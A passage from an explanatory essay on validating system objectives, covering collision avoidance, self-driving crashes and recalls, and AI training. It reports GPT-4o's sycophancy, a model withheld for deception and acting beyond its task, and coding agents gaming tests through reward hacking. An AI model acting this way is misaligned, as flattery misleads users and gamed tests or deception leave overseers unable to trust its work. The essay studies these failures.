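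The dividing line falls at a ratio of 400 to 1, which would be hard to guess from the two costs alone. Pilots and controllers cannot tell whether 10,000 is the right number, though they may have firm views on whether the system should have waited. Like the weight of lesson time in the arithmetic tutor, the ratio is part of the requirement, but people can review it only through its consequences.

The probabilities are environment assumptions. With a table like this, engineers don't need to write a rule about reversals within 100 feet, because the computer recommends a reversal whenever the expected benefit exceeds its cost. It will do this in an encounter like Überlingen only if the model allows for a crew that moves against its advisory. If the engineers assume that every crew complies, the table will be optimized only for encounters in which every crew does.

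### Tuning the costs

Nobody could look up the right costs, so the developers tuned them. They chose a set of costs, computed the table and ran it through large numbers of simulated encounters, counting the near-collisions, alerts and reversals. They compared these counts with TCAS's results, showed problem cases to pilots and other aviation specialists, changed the costs and repeated the process. A table might prevent collisions well yet sound an alarm when two aircraft pass each other with normal separation, which controllers and crews would not tolerate for long. One can think of this process as stakeholder review and scenario analysis applied to behaviour instead of a requirements document.

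Each round takes a lot of computing, so researchers looked for shortcuts. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, cites a 2013 paper that used surrogate modelling to optimise a system for aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways. A surrogate model is a quick statistical approximation of the full simulation, which lets engineers try many combinations of costs and run the full simulation only on the promising ones. Researchers have also worked on inferring the weights from experts' preferences. They show an expert the results of two designs, such as one with fewer near-collisions and another with fewer alerts, and ask which is better. After enough comparisons, they can estimate the expert's trade-off, even if the expert could not have put a number on it.

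This makes the judgement easier to express, but it can still be wrong. Pilots, controllers and passengers might prefer different trade-offs, and an expert who compares totals may overlook a rare encounter in which the preferred design behaves badly. Engineers therefore also search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to find the most likely sequences of events that end in a near-collision. The method can also search for encounters in which a new system fails and an older one does not, since these can be hidden when the new system is better on average.

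### What the proofs found

To cover more than a sample of encounters, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked out the positions and speeds from which each advisory is certain to keep two aircraft apart, and proved the result with a theorem prover. They then compared these safe regions with the advisories in the version of ACAS X under development, and found cases in which the aircraft were outside the safe region for the chosen advisory.

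Such a conflict is not necessarily a fault, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an advisory later. An advisory that would fail if it stayed in force might still begin a good sequence, so the researchers extended their proofs to later advisories. The comparison still gave the developers specific entries to examine, which they might not have found from average results.

The proofs make their own assumptions about the environment. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes the earlier model as a side view of two approaching aircraft, each surrounded by a protected zone shaped like a hockey puck. It also reports that the proof took hundreds of hours of human work, part of which the newer method automates. The early proofs also restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre. The 2021 work on games relaxed this restriction by treating the two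 aircraft as independent players, and proved that under certain conditions one of them has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision whatever the other does. This is closer to Überlingen, where the Tupolev's crew increased their descent partway through. The proof does not establish that ACAS X will recommend that manoeuvre or that the pilot will fly it.

### Why this objective could be checked

ACAS X's developers had the advantage of a narrow task, with 17 possible outputs and encounters that usually last less than a minute. Analysts can also measure the main harm without waiting for collisions, by counting the times that aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. EUROCONTROL assumes this happens about ten times for every actual collision. A reward function for a car would have to weigh many more kinds of harm, often against each other.

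The developers also had decades of radar recordings from which to build realistic encounters, and they could use TCAS, the system already in service, as a baseline. If the table produced from their costs led to fewer near-collisions and fewer needless alerts than TCAS, they didn't need to show that the costs themselves were right. Where the table did better on one measure and worse on the other, they still had to judge whether the tradeoff was acceptable, but they could see how large it was.

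Finally, the table does not change in flight. Engineers can inspect an entry or rerun an encounter and get the same answer, and a regulator can approve the exact table the aircraft will carry. If engineers change a cost, they can compute a new table and repeat all the tests before any aircraft carries it. This would be much harder if the system kept learning in service.

All of this evidence comes from models of pilots and traffic, but the errors in TCAS II were discovered, or proved serious, in real traffic. There has been little chance to find such errors in ACAS X. RTCA published a standard in 2018 for two versions, ACAS Xa for general use on large aircraft and ACAS Xo for special operations such as parallel approaches. Europe was still validating a first set of changes to ACAS Xa in September 2022. In 2026 most airliners still carry TCAS II version 7.1, which meets the European requirement,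 so airlines have little reason to replace working equipment.

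## Automated driving: situations missing from the requirements

The requirements for an automated car are likely to leave out some situations, because city streets produce too many kinds for anyone to list. The developers of ACAS X, by contrast, could simulate millions of versions of one kind of encounter.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a log of how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

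| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
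| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her from more than 100 metres away, but the software never predicted that she would cross the road. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and on a typical goal for its class. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it assigned no goal to an unknown object and so treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its previous positions.

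Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either. This obvious gap in the requirements may not have made much difference here. The software could still use a pedestrian's movement to predict that she would cross, but only while it classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Discarding her past positions probably did more harm, because something that has moved steadily sideways for four seconds will probably continue, whatever it is.

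The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was programmed to hold off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently before hitting the woman at 39 mph.

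The recorded speeds suggest that the delay was not the worst of these decisions, because the software also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. If the car had begun braking immediately within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the hardest braking the police thought possible, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop and had about 22, a margin too small to tell whether it would have stopped in time.

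The design's safety therefore depended on an environment assumption about the operator. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device, and less than five months before the crash Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had assumed that one person would stay alert through long drives with usually nothing to do, much as Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly to a surprise.

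Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. The NTSB listed the company's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber deliberately chose the braking delay, but its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, so the requirement does not seem to have been properly validated.

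Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the situation the software had to handle, so the result is weak evidence about situations they haven't anticipated.

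### The rule to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the accident as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over with her pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, and she suffered severe injuries.

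Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another collision. Cruise's recall notice for 950 vehicles acknowledged that the car might pull over when it should stay where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, later quoted the notice.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, identified three errors that led the car to move on instead of making an emergency stop. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. One could conclude that the rule was sound and only the car's perception failed.

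Cruise's rule was flawed because it allowed the car to drive away from a collision based on an uncertain guess about what it had hit. Leveson's advice to write down what software must *not* do would have been useful. Such a requirement might have prohibited the car from moving after a collision until a person or a sensor had established that nobody was underneath. Cruise would have had to accept more blocked lanes as a result.

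California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the accident. Regulators can't use operational feedback to correct a rule if the operator leaves out the part that shows what is wrong with the rule.

### ISO 21448

No component had broken in either accident. The car industry's older standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, mainly concerns hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise without any fault. These can come from an inadequate specification, from limits on performance, such as a camera that sees poorly in low sun, or from foreseeable misuse. Developers therefore have to address a case like Cruise's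 whether they blame the rule or the car's perception.

The standard divides the scenarios a car might meet into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have examined the scenario and the car handles it safely | Engineers have examined it and the car does not yet handle it safely |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has examined it, but the car would cope | Nobody has examined it, and the car could cause harm |

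For known hazardous scenarios, engineers look for the conditions that trigger the unsafe behaviour. They then change the design, or restrict where and when the car may drive, and test the result. To find unknown ones, they drive on varied roads, simulate unusual combinations of events and monitor cars in service. They then work on any hazardous scenario they find as they do the known ones. They can never show that no unknown hazardous scenarios are left, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is low enough to release the car.

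A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is slow. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous situations, and a car meets each of them once in a million kilometres on average. It will then meet one of them about every 1,000 kilometres. After three million kilometres of testing, the developers will have met about 950 of them. Even if they make the car handle all 950 perfectly, it will still meet one of the other 50 about every 20,000 kilometres, a distance that a large fleet covers very quickly.

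Whether a scenario counts as known or unknown also depends on who analyzed it. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, and the NTSB described the limitations of Uber's software as an anticipated risk that the company had managed badly. The Tempe crash was therefore closer to a known hazardous scenario that Uber had left to the operator. A pedestrian lying under a car that is about to pull over is a better candidate for an unknown one, although a careful analyst might have thought of it.

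### Waymo and the school buses

School buses also belong in the known group. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to do so, but in autumn 2025 some of them stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past while children could still have been crossing.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software also had features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

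This is a clear case of what Jackson calls feature interaction. The requirements lacked an effective rule about whether stopping for a school bus or keeping out of its way should take priority. The case also exposes a difficulty with the four groups in ISO 21448, because a scenario that engineers have tested and classed as safe can become hazardous when somebody changes another part of the software. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests as well as look for new situations.

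Waymo found and changed the behaviour quickly:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

After the update, the software no longer put avoiding obstruction ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The correction took eight weeks from the first known incident, far less than the corrections to TCAS.

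But the violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 when it asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its November update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News.

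One of the later violations had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's November update could not have prevented this, because the design relied on the assistant to answer correctly.

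Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may well be right. But the district wanted cars to obey the law every time, while Waymo was offering cars that broke it less often than people do. Testing cannot settle which requirement is right. Waymo told The Independent that the two sides had nonetheless worked together to collect data on the buses' light patterns.

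In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had counted took place after Waymo said the update was complete. The query is still open and is not a finding that the update failed.

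The update did not end the violations, but it could have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and about nine months of school followed before the query. If 40% of the incidents had happened in those two months and 60% in the next nine, the monthly rate would have fallen by two thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Austin's five additional violations by mid-January, despite the Christmas holidays, don't suggest a dramatic improvement at first.

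Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is better news, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

Waymo has found other hazards in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo issued a recall in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Waymo issued another in June over construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA (2026), the possible causes included giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which resembles the school-bus fault.

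### Checking a reward function

Some researchers train driving software by reinforcement learning, using a *reward function*, a formula that scores each step of a drive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for such formulas. Developers can apply most of them before training, which makes them an early form of validation for an AI objective.

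One check of a reward function compares two outcomes that everybody would rank the same way. In the first, a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. If the crash scores higher, the reward function is flawed.

A reward function can pass that test and still tolerate far too much risk, so another check looks for the point at which it rates a risky trip equal to not driving. If G is the total score for a drive and *p* is the probability of arriving safely, that point satisfies:

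G(parked) = *p* × G(arrival) + (1 − *p*) × G(crash)

Suppose a car earns one point for each percent of the route it completes and loses 950 points if it crashes. Staying parked scores 0 and arriving safely scores 100. A crash halfway scores 50 − 950 = −900. The equation becomes 0 = 100*p* − 900(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.9. This reward function therefore rates a trip with a 10% chance of a crash as no worse than staying at home, and it prefers any trip with a lower chance than that. Other penalties give these results for a 10-kilometre trip:

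| Penalty for a crash | Score for crashing halfway | Crash probability rated equal to not driving | Kilometres driven per crash at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +10 | None, since even a certain crash beats staying parked | – |
| 250 | −200 | 1 in 3 | 25 |
| 950 | −900 | 1 in 10 | 95 |
| 9,999,950 | −9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000,000 |

A reward of 100 for completing a trip and a penalty of 950 for a crash imply that crashing on about one trip in ten is acceptable, which no passenger would agree to. If passengers would accept a crash on one trip in 100,000, the penalty has to be about ten million. As with the costs in ACAS X, people can judge the penalty much more easily once they see what it implies.

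Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. They could calculate the scores for nine of these. Seven of the nine reward functions preferred crashing halfway to staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

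These were research projects, mostly in simulation, and the results aren't direct evidence about the software in commercial taxis. A low penalty for crashing also doesn't necessarily produce a car that crashes, because a car that can arrive safely still scores more by doing so. The flaw matters when being safe means giving something up, for example when the car could refuse to drive in a snowstorm.

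Researchers also have a practical reason to set low crash penalties. A program that is just starting to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is ten million points, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a program that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value during training. Both seem better than leaving the low penalty in the final objective.

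Another check is whether any rewards encourage a habit of good driving instead of a good result. At least 13 of the 19 publications used such rewards, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

The checks are less useful for situations that nobody has thought of. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out, and they advise designers to look for missing attributes, but the designers still have to think of them. If someone had suggested comparing a drive in which a car blocks the road after a collision with one in which it pulls over and drags a person along, any sensible reviewer would have ranked the two correctly.

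All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They trained a program, watched it drive, adjusted the reward function and repeated this until they were satisfied. The final reward function may therefore suit only the conditions in which the team tested it. ACAS X's developers tuned the penalties in its objective in a similar way, but they judged each version by separate safety measures. Knox and colleagues accept changing the objective when watching the system has taught the designers something about what they want from it, but object to changing it just to make learning easier.

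## GPT-4o in April 2025: user feedback that rewarded flattery

The reward functions that Knox and colleagues criticised came from research projects. In April 2025, OpenAI made a related mistake in a product that 500 million people used every week. It updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, recounts that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other, more troubling replies endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and on 2 May it published a detailed account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with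 sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025).

### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large amount of data, and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The developers decide how much weight each signal gets.

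The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was reasonable to add because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

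An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid reply and one flattering reply. The developers add up the scores from each signal:

| Signals in use | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 10 | 6 | Candid |
| Main signal and thumbs | 13 | 12 | Candid |
| Main signal and another new signal | 15 | 13 | Candid |
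| All three | 18 | 19 | Flattering |

Developers who tested each new signal separately would see the candid reply win every time. They would notice the danger only if they also looked at its lead, which falls from four points to one or two. (Memory and newer data aren't reward signals, but they can also change which reply wins.)

OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its reward signals. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its teams concluded that they had given too much weight to the conversations users liked. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o could too easily raise its predicted score without giving better answers. He also says that reinforcement learning always optimizes for the simplest of several rewards. That seems too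 strong, because the weight on each reward also matters, but flattery is certainly easier to learn than good business advice.

### What each check measured

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. Some of these tests were *offline evaluations*, in which developers run a model on a fixed set of prompts. These evaluations covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. None specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

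Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users seeking harmful help from the model, along with questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for deception and false statements, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. The hazards it evaluated did not include excessive praise of well-meaning users.

OpenAI then ran *A/B tests*, in which a small group of users gets a new version and developers compare their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and that those who had it were more likely to come back every day.

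The remaining check was a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Accounts differ on what they found. OpenAI says that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if these discussions were separate from the formal testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI launched the update after identifying the problem.

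OpenAI had to decide whether the doubts of a few experts should outweigh good test results and satisfied users. It went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, considers that decision the company's biggest mistake. Lambert is more sympathetic. He points out that models often feel odd, and that testers can talk themselves into believing that one is good or bad. A company that withheld every model that bothered somebody would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed HH for a few days while somebody worked out what was bothering the testers.

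### The rollback

OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away, and by Sunday the company agreed that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

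OpenAI's correction was much faster than the corrections to TCAS, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. The same ability lets a company release a bad version to everyone, as OpenAI had just done.

The restored version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman had received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At that time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

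The two journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not establish how much sycophancy contributed, and HH was in use for too short a time to explain many of them. OpenAI removed the most obvious flattery within days of users' complaints, but took months to address the slower and more serious problem.

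### Where the error was

OpenAI's written specification correctly ruled out sycophancy. The version of the *Model Spec* (2025) in force at the time tells the assistant to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and a reply that only praises the poem counts as a violation.

The problem arose between the Model Spec and the training. Compliance with the Model Spec was one factor OpenAI considered when it chose reward signals, but other signals could outweigh it. Something similar happened on Mars Polar Lander, where a system requirement was never included in the software requirements.

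Whether this was a failure of verification or of validation depends on the specification. It was a verification failure with respect to the Model Spec, because GPT-4o did not do what the Model Spec prescribes and OpenAI had no evaluation that would have shown this. But the reward signals were also a specification, and the training produced more of what they rewarded. By that standard, the failure was a validated-but-wrong requirement, because OpenAI had approved the wrong objective and then trained the model on it successfully.

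The Model Spec was useful even though it did not prevent the error. Lambert knows respected people in AI who think OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the reaction. He disagrees, and credits OpenAI with having already said publicly that it did not want sycophantic models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target and does not claim that the company's models already comply perfectly.

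### What users' approval can validate

Like the pupils' ratings of the arithmetic tutor, a thumbs-based signal works only if users approve of replies that help them. They often do when they can see the result for themselves. If a program doesn't run or a translation is in the wrong language, a thumbs-down is good evidence of a fault. Approval is less reliable evidence that a reply helped when the consequences come later. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up and then lose their savings on the plan the following year.

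OpenAI's A/B tests relied on much the same assumption, because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use. If training on users' approval has made a model too agreeable, a test of users' approval is unlikely to reveal the problem. A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked HH.

Average ratings can also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In a test with 10,000 people, that would be seven. Even if the model harmed all seven, their ratings would hardly affect the average, and some of them might rate the model highly.

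In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with the business plan, because its owner will eventually learn that the praise was wrong. It would do less for someone who becomes dependent on the chatbot and stays satisfied. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more, but either way, developers can't assume that people who keep coming back are benefiting.

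Some users complained about HH, and some felt they had lost a friend when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025. If adults are entitled to a chatbot they enjoy, and a company shouldn't overrule its users for their own good, that applies to both groups. What someone likes in the middle of a conversation may also differ from what they would want if they thought about it, so developers should probably ask about both.

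They could also ask someone other than the user to rate the answers. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. An outside rater has no reason to enjoy praise for someone else's poem, but may know less about what the user needs.

### Blocking a launch because of behaviour

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of expert judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give hands-on testing more weight and publish fuller release notes.

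By August, OpenAI had a measure of sycophancy and was using it as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests, gives scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

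Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, accepts that this is a large improvement, but worries that training against a sycophancy score will eventually teach models to flatter people in ways they don't notice. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out if the scoring misses subtle flattery. On a related aspect of safety, Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

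In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that the company had also worked with more than 170 mental health experts and added an evaluation of emotional reliance. The same month, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal gives a team a reason to approve another model like HH.

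The GPT-5 measurements are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception, hallucinations and simulated conversations about mental health. Sycophancy does not appear in any heading in its chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment, although tests under other headings could cover it.

The best evidence that OpenAI will block a launch over behaviour came on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly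 at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and called it the company's most aligned model. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra never did, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Good results for one model evidently don't guarantee good behaviour from its successor.

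OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the cancellation. The paper argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. If the documents cover the choice of reward signals, reviewers could catch a mistake like HH's before training finishes.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a more capable model because of its behavior, which it had not been willing to do with HH. But the decision was easier in one respect, because internal tests had revealed the problem and deception is an obvious safety concern. OpenAI's May 2025 promise also covers models that users love and that do well on every evaluation but seem slightly off to a few experienced testers. The GPT-6.1 case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with such a model.

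## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

OpenAI relied partly on users' opinions to judge GPT-4o's replies. Developers who train a model to write code have a reward signal that seems more objective, because they can run the code. They usually do this with automated tests, short programs that give the code an input and compare its output with the expected one. Outside training, people also use tests to direct a *coding agent*, a model that edits files and runs programs on its own. The agent writes code, runs the tests and revises the code until it passes.

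Suppose a shop wants a program to calculate delivery charges and gives an agent 20 tests. R is that every customer pays the right charge, and S is that the program passes the 20 tests. W is the claim that if the program passes the tests, it will charge every customer correctly. When a person writes the program, W is usually close to true, because the natural way to pass is to write a program that works. But a program that only looks up the 20 expected answers would also pass, and so would almost any program if the agent could edit the tests. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming* when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not want.

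### Rising scores and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this kind of problem grows as training continues, using written answers rather than code. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its score as the reward signal. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate its preferences, then trained a language model to score well on one proxy. At any point in training, they could check how the large model scored the answers.

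The proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If Q is the large model's score, this formula fitted the results for reinforcement learning:

Q(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here the distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the model at the start of training. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The logarithm is natural, and Q is zero at the start. The constant α reflects how much optimisation improves true quality, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation erodes that gain.

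With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, Q peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 = 1, so *d* is about 2.72 and Q is 2.72 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.36. If training continues to *d* = 5, Q falls to 0.98. When *d* reaches about 7.4, Q is back to zero and the model is no better than when it started. Developers who watched only the proxy score would have seen it improve steadily throughout.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so quality peaked later and higher. Fresh feedback should also help. If the developers in the example stopped at *d* = 2.5, collected new judgements, retrained the proxy and then trained for another 2.5, the formula predicts a total gain of 2.71 instead of 0.98. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the two distances can be added, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

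The formula has held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits training methods without a separate reward model. But the original experiment treats the large model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out cases like GPT-4o's flattery, in which people approve of the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues also warned that the formula might break down for models that can actively manipulate the proxy. Coding agents can do this, although the models in the original experiment were too weak to.

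### What METR and ImpossibleBench measured

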